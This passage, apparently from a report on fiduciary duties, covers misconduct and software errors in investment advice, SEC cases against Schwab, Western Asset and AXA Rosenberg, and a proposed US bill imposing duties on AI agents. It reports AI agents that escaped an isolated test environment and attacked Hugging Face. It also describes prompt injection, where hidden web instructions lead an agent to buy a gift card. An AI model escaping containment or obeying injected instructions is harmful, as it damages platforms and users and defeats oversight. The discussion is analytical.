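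The officials may choose this way out of disloyalty, to reward friends with other people's pensions. They may just as easily believe, honestly, that they can judge someone better after meeting them a few times. The study can't distinguish between these motives, and the pensioners get the same return either way.

### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

People often blame poor financial advice on commissions. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested this by looking at how advisers invest their own money. An adviser who recommends expensive funds only for the commission would not be expected to buy them personally. Two large Canadian firms provided the records of more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients from 1999 to 2013, including most of the advisers' personal accounts.

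The advisers bought the same sort of funds for themselves as for their clients. Their own funds charged an average of 2.44% a year and their clients' funds 2.35%. Both groups traded often, chased recent winners and diversified too little. After adjusting for risk, both earned about 3% a year less than they would have from passive investments. Over ten years, a gap of that size leaves an investor with roughly a quarter less money.

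Most of these advisers seem to have believed in what they sold. They held the same funds themselves, and they kept the same habits after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to reassure. A duty of loyalty would have done little for their clients, because the advisers were already investing their clients' money the way they invested their own.

The study doesn't rule out conflicts of interest in the industry. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that some advisers may still have acted to earn commissions, and that in other settings a firm could profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. The advisers in the study weren't discretionary managers, because they needed the client's agreement to each trade. A manager with full discretion and the same beliefs could do the same harm without persuading anyone.

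Advisers with sincere beliefs also tend to apply them to everyone. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) found that Canadian advisers put clients into similar portfolios regardless of their age or risk tolerance, and that the adviser's own portfolio predicted the client's well.

### Misconduct and its consequences

Some advisers do cheat. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the public records of all 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They found that 7.28% of current advisers had at least one customer dispute or disciplinary case that indicated fraud or other wrongdoing. The median payment to a customer was $40,000. Their later review, *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), put the share with a history of serious misconduct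 at about one in fifteen.

An adviser's record can cover a whole career, so this figure isn't a yearly rate of cheating. It also misses misconduct that customers never noticed, and includes brokers who don't manage anyone's portfolio. But about a third of the advisers with a record had offended more than once, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, which random mistakes can't explain.

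About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but other firms in the industry hire 44% of those within a year. As a result, roughly 72 of every 100 offenders are still advising people a year later. Those who move earn about 10% less. Misconduct is more common at firms that serve retail customers and in counties with many elderly residents. Anyone can look up an adviser's record for free, but the people who most need to check are probably the least likely to know the record exists.

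A policy statement can deal with some of this in advance. If Ruth allows only low-cost index funds, no manager, dishonest or sincere, can put her into a fund that charges 2.4%. She gives up the chance of finding an unusually good manager, which the record suggests is a small loss. She can also forbid the firm to take payments from the funds it buys. That rule will matter if she uses an AI agent. Reuter and Schoar (2024) warn in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* that automated advice could be cheap and tailored but have conflicts of interest built into algorithms that neither households nor regulators can read. But she could check the agent's holdings against a list of permitted funds without understanding how it chose them.

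## Schwab, Western Asset and AXA Rosenberg: software inside the mandate

A list of permitted funds can keep Ruth's money out of bad funds, but it can't show which of the permitted funds suit her. Before a manager trades, somebody has to find out what the money is for, when she will need it and how much she could afford to lose. Many firms now use software to collect this information, choose the investments and check them against the client's limits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, has brought several cases over failures in this process.

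### The duty to know the client

The European Union's 2014 directive MiFID II requires portfolio managers to assess whether their service and trades suit the client. The firm must ask about the client's experience, finances, ability to bear losses, tolerance for risk and objectives, including how long they want to invest. Without this information, it may not recommend anything. Ability to bear losses is separate from tolerance for risk, because Ruth might stay calm if her savings fell by a third but still be unable to pay for her care. A later regulation adds that a firm is just as responsible for the assessment when it uses an automated system.

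American law reaches a similar result through fiduciary duty. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser must reasonably understand the client's objectives. For an ordinary client, the adviser must at least ask about their finances, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. A full financial plan generally also requires details such as debts, tax status and insurance. A pension fund's mandate usually sets out the objectives, so the manager of its bond portfolio doesn't have to learn about the fund's other assets.

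The adviser generally has to keep an ordinary client's details up to date too. If Ruth's adviser learns that she has retired or divorced, it may have to ask her again what she needs.

Clients can narrow the adviser's job but can't waive its fiduciary duty, so a contract can't declare that the adviser isn't a fiduciary or excuse all its conflicts of interest in advance. The SEC also thinks a retail client's contract can rarely, if ever, include a clause that claims to waive rights the client can't legally waive. Paula Armitage's trustees had much more protection than these rules allow an adviser. The same duties apply to automated advisers, often called robo-advisers.

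### What a questionnaire misses

A robo-adviser typically collects information about its clients through an online questionnaire. Ruth might enter her age, income and savings, say when she will need the money, and choose what she would do if her portfolio fell by 20%. The software turns her answers into a score and matches it to one of a few ready-made portfolios.

A questionnaire has some advantages over a conversation. Every client answers the same questions, and the software records the answers. It also has to use them to choose a portfolio, unlike the Canadian advisers who gave clients similar portfolios whatever their age or risk tolerance.

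But the software has only the client's answers to the form. Suppose Ruth has $200,000 to invest and says she won't need it for ten years, so the software puts 80% into shares. She has promised to help pay for her sister's care, but the form has no question about promises to relatives. A year later, shares have fallen by 30%, her portfolio is worth $152,000, and her sister needs $40,000. That is more than a quarter of Ruth's money, up from a fifth when she filled in the form.

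The question about a 20% fall has a different weakness, which is that Ruth has to imagine what she would do, and people who have never lost much money may not know. The form also can't detect that she is confused, or that Daniel is sitting beside her and choosing the answers.

An AI agent that could talk to Ruth and read her bank statements might do better, for example by asking why she sends her sister money every month. It would still need to ask again as her life changed, and a provider that wants customers to sign up quickly has a reason to keep the questioning short.

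### Schwab's cash allocation

Knowing the client doesn't help much if the firm chooses the portfolio for its own benefit. Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee but kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

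The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) covers March 2015 to November 2018. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios, and advertised the service as free of hidden fees. Its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said Schwab actually based the amount on "how much money the company wanted to make".

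Clients might not notice what they give up, because it never appears as a charge on their statements. Suppose Ruth has $100,000 in such an account, including $10,000 in cash. The bank pays her 0.5% on the cash and lends it at 3%, so it keeps $250 a year. If a bond fund would have paid her 2.5%, she earns $200 a year less by holding the cash.

The software here worked as programmed. Its owner had built a conflict of interest into the portfolios, and the software implemented them for every client.

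Schwab defended the product in a statement that appears in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022). It said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some of their money in cash, and that it didn't hide how it earned revenue. Someone has to pay for the service, and $250 may be less than a human adviser would charge, but Ruth can't compare that price with anyone else's unless she knows she is paying it.

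Clients who sued on their own failed at first. InvestmentNews reported that a week before the SEC's announcement, a federal judge dismissed a class action that put the missed gains at up to $500 million. She ruled that a statute restricting securities class actions barred her court from hearing it.

The order didn't end the practice of holding cash. According to Schwab, the cash allocation was still a required feature in June 2026. The cash was earning 3.21% at the time, a rate Schwab sets each month to match the yield on one of its money market funds.

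A smaller firm had the same conflict for longer. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), Ally put 30% of each of its "Cash-Enhanced" accounts into cash from September 2019, and for three years recommended these accounts by default. Its affiliated broker received a share of the interest, which helped make up for the advisory fee Ally didn't charge. Ally told clients the cash was a buffer against risk. It also said it managed portfolios by Modern Portfolio Theory, the mathematics behind the airline and oil company example, but it applied the theory only to the other 70%. It corrected that statement in October 2022, four months after the Schwab order, but didn't properly disclose the conflict until August 2025.

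### How software checks a limit

Managers also use software to enforce the limits in a client's mandate. The usual process has five steps:

1. A compliance officer turns each written limit into a coded rule.
2. Someone records the facts the rules depend on, such as who issued each security, what type it is and who may own it.
3. Before each trade, the software works out what the portfolio would contain afterwards and tests it against the rules.
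4. If the trade would break a rule, the software blocks it or sends it to a person who can approve or reject it.
5. Overnight, the software tests every portfolio again at the latest prices and lists any breaches for staff to investigate.

Suppose Ruth's $200,000 mandate allows at most 5% in any one company, and she owns 150 shares of a company at $60 each. Her manager wants to buy 20 more with cash from the portfolio.

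| Event | Value of the holding | Value of the portfolio | Share | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth owns 150 shares | $9,000 | $200,000 | 4.5% | Nothing |
| The manager orders 20 more | $10,200 if the order goes through | $200,000 | 5.1% | Blocks the order |
| The manager orders 16 instead | $9,960 | $200,000 | 4.98% | Allows the order |
| The price rises to $75 | $12,450 | $202,490 | 6.1% | Reports a breach overnight |
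| The manager sells 32 shares | $10,050 | $202,490 | 4.96% | Clears the breach |

No check before a trade could have prevented the breach caused by the price rise. The table assumes that Ruth's other investments didn't change in value. Selling 31 shares would have left her 50 cents over the limit.

A large withdrawal can have the same effect. If Ruth had taken out $30,000 in cash while the shares were still at $60, her $9,960 holding would have become 5.9% of the remaining $170,000.

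Even this rule, "5% in any one company", leaves the coder to decide whether a company's bonds count along with its shares, whether subsidiaries count as the same company, and whether to include shares that Ruth owns through a fund. The coder also has to account for orders that haven't gone through yet. If the holding starts at 150 shares, one order for 10 more would bring it to 4.8%, but two such orders would bring it to 5.1%.

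Other clauses can't become rules unless someone replaces them with something narrower. "Avoid companies that harm the environment" works only after a person lists those companies, and the software then enforces the list, including its mistakes. No list can replace "invest prudently" or "act in Ruth's best interest". The SEC gives the example of a cautious client for whom certain derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) may be suitable as protection against rising interest rates but unsuitable as a bet. A rule based only on the type of investment would treat both trades the same way.

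### Western Asset: the wrong label

Western Asset Management, a large bond manager, had a system much like the one above, and it worked at first. *SEC and DOL Reach $21 Million Settlement with Adviser*, an account by the law firm Goodwin on JD Supra, describes what happened next.

On 31 January 2007 the firm bought $50 million of a private security for its clients. The offering documents barred pension plans covered by ERISA, a federal law, from owning it, and the compliance system listed it as an asset-backed security that those plans couldn't hold. The next day, a compliance officer following up an exception from the overnight check had the security's type changed to "corporate debt", which was how market data providers described it. The system allowed ERISA plans to hold corporate debt, so the change automatically removed its restriction on the security. The compliance staff didn't independently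 check the offering documents.

Western Asset then put more than $90 million of the security into 99 pension accounts. The Department of Labor's *US Labor Department and Securities and Exchange Commission reach combined $21M* says that the firm's system recognised the ban and the firm overrode it. But the officer may have thought the change only corrected a label. Either way, the software enforced the rule correctly until a person changed the label it relied on, and afterwards it approved every purchase.

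The error lasted 20 months, and Western Asset discovered it only because a former client pointed it out in October 2008. The firm restored the ban and investigated. Its staff searched clients' guidelines for key words, but the search missed a relevant restriction in two accounts. In December its compliance committee concluded that no guideline had been breached.

The firm's policy was to correct errors immediately and repay any loss, but it defined "error" so narrowly that this one didn't count. It considered selling in early 2009, held back because the price had fallen, and sold at a loss between May and June. It told the pension clients in August 2010, nearly two years after learning of the problem. The SEC (2014) concluded that the firm had put its interests above its clients' and, by keeping quiet, had avoided reimbursing them.

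A second order the same day concerned trades that Western Asset had arranged between its clients' accounts, at prices that deprived the sellers of about $6.2 million. Compliance staff were supposed to approve each trade in advance, but the firm gave them too few resources to monitor the trades properly.

Western Asset was in trouble again in June 2026, this time over decisions that people hadn't entered in the system. AltsWire's *Western Asset Management to Pay $100M SEC Penalty Over Cherry-Picking Scheme* reports that staff, including some in compliance, knew that a manager wasn't promptly recording which clients his trades were for. A manager who can wait to see how trades turn out can give the profitable ones to favoured clients. Software could prevent this quite easily by refusing any order that doesn't name the client.

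### AXA Rosenberg: decimals and percentages

At AXA Rosenberg, software chose most of the investments. One part of its model estimated which shares would do well, another estimated their risks, and a third, the optimizer, weighed the two and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model. Two programmers made a mistake when they connected it to the optimizer, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) describes.

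Some parts of the risk model sent their figures as percentages and others as decimals, and the optimizer failed to convert some of the decimals. A risk of 12%, for example, could arrive as 12 or as 0.12, and without conversion the optimizer would treat 0.12 as a hundredth of its true size. The unconverted figures were for "common factor" risks, which many shares have in common, such as those from belonging to the same industry or country, so the optimizer gave these risks far too little weight.

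Clients complained of poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, but the firm blamed market volatility. A separate limit on how far each portfolio's industry weights could differ from its benchmark's might have revealed the excess exposure, even though nobody knew about the bug.

An employee found the mistake in June 2009 while comparing the model with its planned replacement, and he wanted to fix it at once. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, had developed the original model. He told the employee and the others who knew to keep quiet and wait for the new version. When the employee asked whether to tell the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no. That October, when a director asked the board about the model's poor performance, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

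By early November the firm had fixed the error in all portfolios, though some members of the committee that authorised the American changes didn't know what they were for. An employee who "felt compelled" to speak then told the chief executive about the error. The firm disclosed it to the SEC on 31 March 2010, at the end of the day examiners arrived at its offices, and to clients two weeks later. The error had affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. The order doesn't separate the losses before June 2009 from those during the concealment, so it isn't clear how much Rosenberg's silence cost clients.

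### Who paid

| Case | Whom the SEC sanctioned | Repaid to clients | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Three related firms and Barr Rosenberg | $217 million | $25 million from the firms, $2.5 million from Rosenberg |
| Western Asset's coding error, 2014 | The firm | About $10 million | $1 million to the SEC, $1 million to the Department of Labor |
| Schwab, 2022 | Three subsidiaries | About $52 million, including interest | $135 million, which also went towards compensating clients |
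| Ally, 2026 | The firm | Nothing | $500,000 |

Western Asset, Schwab, Ally and Rosenberg all settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Rosenberg was the only individual the SEC sanctioned in these cases. Besides the penalty, he accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to the SEC (2011). The SEC didn't charge the programmers who made the mistake. It also took no action against a senior executive who played a limited part in the concealment, because he had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated with the investigation. The SEC (2012) describes these as its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

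That seems a sensible way to treat people who work with complicated software. If the SEC punished every programmer who made a mistake, staff would have more reason to hide mistakes. Firms still need a reason to look for errors, though, and in Western Asset's case the SEC treated both the careless purchase and the delay as violations.

SEC inspections contributed to the investigations of Schwab and Western Asset, and prompted AXA Rosenberg to confess. This is an advantage over the supervision of English attorneys, which usually starts with a complaint. When one model runs hundreds of portfolios, inspectors can help Ruth without looking at hers, because a fault they find in another portfolio may then be fixed in the model.

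The SEC still acted late. AXA Rosenberg's clients learned of the error three years after it began, and Schwab settled more than three years after the end of the period the settlement covered.

### American rules on automated advice in 2026

Robo-advisers in the United States still work under the general fiduciary duty. In 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposed rule that would have required advisers to "eliminate or neutralize" conflicts of interest from their use of AI (Cohen Milstein, *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors’ AI Use*, 2025). A firm can still usually deal with a conflict by disclosing it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Schwab could therefore keep its cash allocation, which it might have had to change under the proposal.

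SEC chairman Paul Atkins defends relying on general principles. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI Strategy, Governance and the Discipline of Principles* (2026) quotes him as saying "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium". The Schwab and Ally cases support him, since the SEC didn't need a special rule to bring either. A detailed rule about AI might also be out of date within a year or two.

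This makes the SEC's use of its general powers more important. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* reports that all but one of the SEC's fiduciary cases against advisers under Atkins have rested on undisclosed conflicts rather than the wider duty of care. On that record, a firm that hides how it profits from its software runs a bigger risk of an SEC case than one that discloses everything but tests its software badly, even though the second firm could easily cost Ruth more.

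Inspections may fill part of this gap. According to AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*, examiners planned to check whether automated advice matches what firms tell clients and what firms know about those clients, particularly older investors. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that examiners are also asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI.

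Guidance is scarcer. In March 2026 the Department of Labor cancelled explanatory material on who counts as a fiduciary, including a section on robo-advisers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Death of 2024 DOL Fiduciary Rule Could Affect Robo-Advice* (2026). In October the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, as The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports.

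How far these duties reach beyond traditional advisers is also unsettled. According to Orrick (2026), an SEC official, Daly, has suggested that investors could put questions to AI agents trained on a fund's documents, but he acknowledged that regulators would have to work out how to classify and supervise such tools. Some brokerages also let AI agents trade. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked Atkins for the SEC's view of this practice, including who should hold the developers to account. If Ruth connected a general-purpose AI agent to her brokerage account, its provider might argue that it had only sold her software and was not her adviser.

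## The AI AGENT Act: fiduciary duties written for software agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would give people a right to use AI agents on large online platforms and impose duties on those agents much like a fiduciary's. The bill would make it harder for a provider to argue that it only sold Ruth some software. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes it as the first federal bill to deal with the power of AI agents.

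### Where the bill stands

Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and asked for comments. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that about 700 AI agents carried out the attack and that Warner cited the attack when he presented the bill.

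The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate commerce committee, where Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. An earlier Warner bill on access to platforms, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025), had a Republican and a Democratic co-sponsor but has not become law either.

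The text seems to have changed little between June and July. The introduced bill is 25 pages long, like the draft, and *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the same main duties, but a summary wouldn't show small changes in wording.

### The custodial user agent

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, covers a "custodial user agent", which is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A good power of attorney has the same features.

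A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Ruth's AI agent would therefore have a right to use the biggest shopping sites and perhaps the biggest banks, but not her credit union. Someone who runs an AI agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so if Ruth installed an open-source agent on her own computer, she would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's interface.

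Unlike the laws on durable powers of attorney, the draft has no rule for a user who loses mental capacity. Ruth couldn't tell from it whether her AI agent's authority would continue, or who could revoke it for her.

### The duties and their older counterparts

| Duty in the draft | Older counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Act within the user's directions and reasonable expectations | The first duty in section 114 of the power of attorney act | No express fallback to the user's best interest |
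| Don't benefit at the user's expense | The duty of loyalty | Permits a benefit that costs the user nothing |
| Don't cause any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user | The duty of care | Could forbid a risk that a careful person would take |
| Act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | The duty of care | No higher standard for special skills |
| Keep real-time records and show them to the user on request | The agent's duty to keep records | Only the user has a right to see them |
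| Don't pass on authority without express, specific and revocable consent | Delegation as an express-grant act under section 201 | Whoever receives the authority owes the same duties |
| No waiver of any duty, by any form of consent | The irreducible core in *Armitage v Nurse* | Protects care as well as honesty |

The loyalty clause forbids acts that "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but the agent is software, and a benefit such as a hotel's commission goes to its provider. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, since the clause would otherwise forbid almost nothing. Adding "or its provider" after "custodial user agent" would remove the doubt.

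Even on the wider reading, providers could take commissions. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, accepts affiliate links, which pay whoever sent the customer, as long as the AI agent doesn't put its own interests ahead of the user's. Suppose two equally good hotels charge $200, and one pays the provider $20 per booking. The AI agent may choose the one that pays. If that hotel raises its price to $230, choosing it becomes a breach, but Ruth will notice only if she looks up the other hotel herself. The draft doesn't require the provider to tell her about the $20.

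The ban on foreseeable harm may be too strict. Anyone who buys shares for Ruth can foresee that they might fall, and the prudent investor rule protects a trustee who chose them carefully. This clause has no explicit protection of that kind, though a court could infer it from the requirement that an act "will result in" harm. The standard of care, however, may be too lenient. A prudent person might compare five insurers before renewing Ruth's policy, but software could compare fifty almost as easily.

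Only Ruth can demand the records, so her guardian would have to rely on other law. The AI agent also needn't produce any records she told it to delete. Someone who had borrowed her phone to steal from her could use that exception to remove the evidence.

The ban on waivers goes much further than trust law. Paula Armitage's trustees could excuse their own negligence with one clause, but a provider under this bill couldn't. The provider also couldn't use its terms of service to lower what Ruth may reasonably expect, because the draft disregards any term that conflicts with the duties. But the ban also prevents Ruth from making some choices that a principal can make with a human agent, such as accepting a less careful agent who charges nothing.

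### New controls: data, registration and certifiers

A human fiduciary may not exploit a principal's secrets, but the draft restricts data use in more detail. An AI agent may use Ruth's data only as reasonably necessary for the services she asked for, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale. Davis Wright Tremaine expect this to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. According to Warner's section-by-section summary, providers could also sell advertising that doesn't depend on tracking the user.

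The limits partly address consumer advocates' general complaint about AI agents. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls AI agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which sellers base each customer's price on what they know about that customer. The draft would stop Ruth's provider from selling her history to a shop, but it wouldn't clearly stop the shop from working out what she will pay by watching how her agent behaves.

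Every provider would have to register with the FTC, which could accept the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. As worded, the draft would apparently let an AI agent work for up to six months before anyone checked it, whereas Daniel can't use an English lasting power of attorney until it has been registered.

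Certifiers would publish standards at least as strict as the draft's duties and assess providers periodically. If a provider held a valid certificate, the FTC would have to presume that it complied until someone proved otherwise. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but ten providers could each pay 10% of it. If providers chose their own certifiers, a strict certifier might lose business.

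The FTC could remove a provider from the register for violating the duties. It could also fine the provider, counting each affected user as a separate violation. A provider that cost 10,000 users $30 each would face 10,000 violations, although hardly any of those users would sue over $30. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but gives them no right to sue.

The Act is less clear about when the provider is responsible for a single mistake. The duties apply to the AI agent, while the provider must take reasonable measures to make it comply and is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. If an AI agent once sent $5,000 of Ruth's money to the wrong person, a provider with reasonable measures in place might avoid a fine, but another clause seems to let the FTC deregister it for that one violation.

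The scheme also depends on the FTC being willing to run it. Goodman points out that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president fire the agency's commissioners, and thinks the registration requirement may assume more independence than the agency has. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that this wasn't the time for new laws. Ferguson thinks consumer protection and product liability law should be tried first. He rejects talk of AI agents as independent actors because, he says, if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool.

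### When a platform may refuse an AI agent

Platforms would have to maintain an interface for AI agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform with its own AI agent would have to give competitors functionally equivalent access. It could charge for unusually heavy use, such as checking a price thousands of times an hour, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk.

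This resembles a bank's duty to accept a power of attorney under sections 119 and 120 of the uniform act, with some important differences:

| | Bank and human agent | Large platform and AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What proves the authority | An acknowledged document | A verifiable request from a registered provider's AI agent |
| Refusal over suspected abuse | Allowed if someone reports it to adult protective services | Allowed if the AI agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity |
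| Other main grounds | Good-faith belief that the document is invalid or doesn't cover the transaction | No registration, revoked consent, or failure to meet the platform's security and privacy standards |
| Who reviews a refusal | A court | The FTC |
| Protection for relying on false authority | Yes, if the bank acts in good faith | None in the draft |

The word "repeatedly" is a problem because a platform may spot the first theft. The platform could presumably still hold that payment if it would have held the same payment from Ruth herself, since an AI agent gets no greater rights of access than its user has.

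A platform that refuses an AI agent on security grounds must report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the fault. The platform can keep the agent out in the meantime, so Ruth might wait about as long as a bank can make Daniel wait for the money for her boiler.

The last row of the table matters most to platforms, because the draft imposes on them a duty to accept without the protection banks get in return. Davis Wright Tremaine also suggests that compulsory access could give attackers more ways in, a fair concern after the Hugging Face attack.

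Technology companies have fought similar bills. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports that a Senate bill against discrimination by large platforms has returned after earlier versions failed amid strong opposition. Passing a law might not be enough. Goodman notes that the European Union has struggled to enforce comparable rules against Apple and Meta.

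### Credentials, payment mandates and logs

The draft tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to find or write technical standards for delegation. The basic method already exists. OAuth, a widely used standard, gives an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. With Ruth's bank, it could work like this:

1. Ruth signs in to the bank herself and sees what the AI agent is asking to do.
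2. She approves part of it, such as paying three named companies up to $300 each.
3. The bank gives the AI agent a token, a code linked to those permissions, which expires after an hour.
4. The AI agent presents the token with each request, and the bank rejects anything outside the permissions.
5. If Ruth changes her mind, the bank cancels the token and issues no more.

The expiry time limits the damage if a company doesn't learn of a cancellation. If the company checks only whether a token has expired, a dismissed AI agent can keep using a one-hour token for up to an hour and a 90-day token for up to 90 days. To stop the agent at once, the company must check each request against a current list of cancelled tokens. This is simple for a bank that issued the token itself, but harder when Ruth cancels with the provider and several shops and payment firms must be told.

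A signed payment mandate, as used in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025), covers one purchase or a group of purchases. Suppose Ruth approves "a pump for my boiler model, under $200, by Friday", and her phone signs that instruction with a secret key. The seller or payment firm can check that nobody has altered the instruction and that the purchase fits it. Either would reject a pump at $240, but would catch the wrong pump at $180 only if the mandate described the right one precisely enough. The signature can't prove that Ruth understood the instruction or that she was the one holding the phone.

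An AI agent can log that it bought a pump at 10:14 for $180, but Goodman writes that reliable records of why an agent acted aren't available yet. When several AI agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. Without a record of an agent's reasons, it is hard to tell whether it honestly misread Ruth's taste in hotels or favored the one that pays commission. A list of the hotels it rejected, with their prices, would help, but the draft doesn't require one.

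The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside services, makes authorisation optional, and Genasci Smith and colleagues report that companies use authorisation inconsistently. They also found a gap in the draft Act, which would require NIST to publish a standard for delegation but would not require providers to adopt it. They suggest making compliance a condition of registration.

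### AI agents that log in as the user

When an AI agent logs in with Ruth's password, the bank can't tell the agent from Ruth, so it can't refuse a request that goes beyond what she allowed. Its records also won't show whether she or the agent made a payment.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill doesn't address AI agents that control a user's browser in this way. It is written as if they will come in by a separate "door". The definition makes this omission worse. An agent that passes itself off as Ruth is hardly acting in a "transparent" manner, so its provider could argue that it isn't a custodial user agent and owes none of the duties. Users of the riskiest kind of access would then have the least protection.

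The separate interface might still draw most AI agents away from browsers. A platform required to offer one would have a better case for blocking agents that impersonate customers, and providers would prefer access that nobody could cut off without a reason. But on platforms with fewer than 50 million customers, which would not have to build the interface, Ruth would still have to choose between handing over her password and doing the job herself.

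### Who pays when an AI agent exceeds its authority

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than they expected. Suppose Ruth expected to pay about $250 a night, and the agent books three non-refundable nights at $900 each. If the booking binds her, she owes $2,700 instead of about $750.

The bill doesn't settle whether the booking binds Ruth. Under US law on electronic signatures, software can make a contract for someone only if its action is legally attributable to that person, which is the point in dispute. Apparent authority might help the hotel if Ruth had done something to make the booking look authorised. Better credentials could therefore help or hurt her. A token limited to $300 a night would have blocked the booking, while one with no price limit would be evidence that she had allowed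 it.

Payment law gives Ruth only partial protection. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits what customers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. But if a customer gives someone access to an account, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop allowing them. A bank could argue that Ruth gave the provider access when she shared her password.

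Sometimes an outsider will be at fault, as in a prompt injection attack, where someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the AI agent follows them as if they came from its user. Davis Wright Tremaine expects honest sellers to shape their pages to influence AI agents too, and thinks it may be hard to separate persuasion from interference. The bill has no rule for dividing the loss among Ruth, the seller, the platform and the provider if a hidden instruction makes her AI agent buy a $500 gift card.

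The draft sets up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake" by AI agents. The group's task does not cover harm to users.

Other members of Congress have taken up liability directly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Biometric Update reports that Warner has separately pressed the Treasury for clearer rules on AI agents in financial services.

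### The Stanford proposal: consent before high-stakes acts

In August 2026 Genasci Smith and colleagues proposed a framework that overlaps with Warner's but differs on several points:

| | Warner's draft | Stanford brief |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duties | The AI agent, with the provider taking reasonable measures | The companies that develop and deploy it |
| Commissions and similar deals | No specific duty to disclose them | The companies must disclose any that could influence the AI agent |
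| Using data for advertising | Banned, even with consent | Allowed with informed consent |
| High-stakes acts | No separate consent | The user must agree first |
| Harmful incidents | Users and platforms can complain to the FTC | The companies must report them to the FTC |

The brief is clearer that the companies would owe the duties, since software has no assets to pay a judgment. Without a statute, courts probably wouldn't impose a duty of loyalty on the companies, because agency law requires the user to control the agent directly. The duties would apply only while an AI agent was using authority delegated by a user, and at first only in regulated fields such as finance and health care. That would cover Ruth's savings but not most of her shopping, which Warner's bill includes.

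On data, Warner's ban seems safer for most people, who tend to click through consent requests. The brief's approach lets someone who understands the bargain choose a cheaper service.

The Stanford proposal's consent requirement resembles the power of attorney act's list of powers that must be granted expressly, but an AI agent would have to ask before each high-stakes act, when the user could see the amount and the recipient. Helen initialled the gift line only once, years before Carol used it. The draft has no similar requirement, although the FTC could set narrower terms for AI agents in particular commercial settings.

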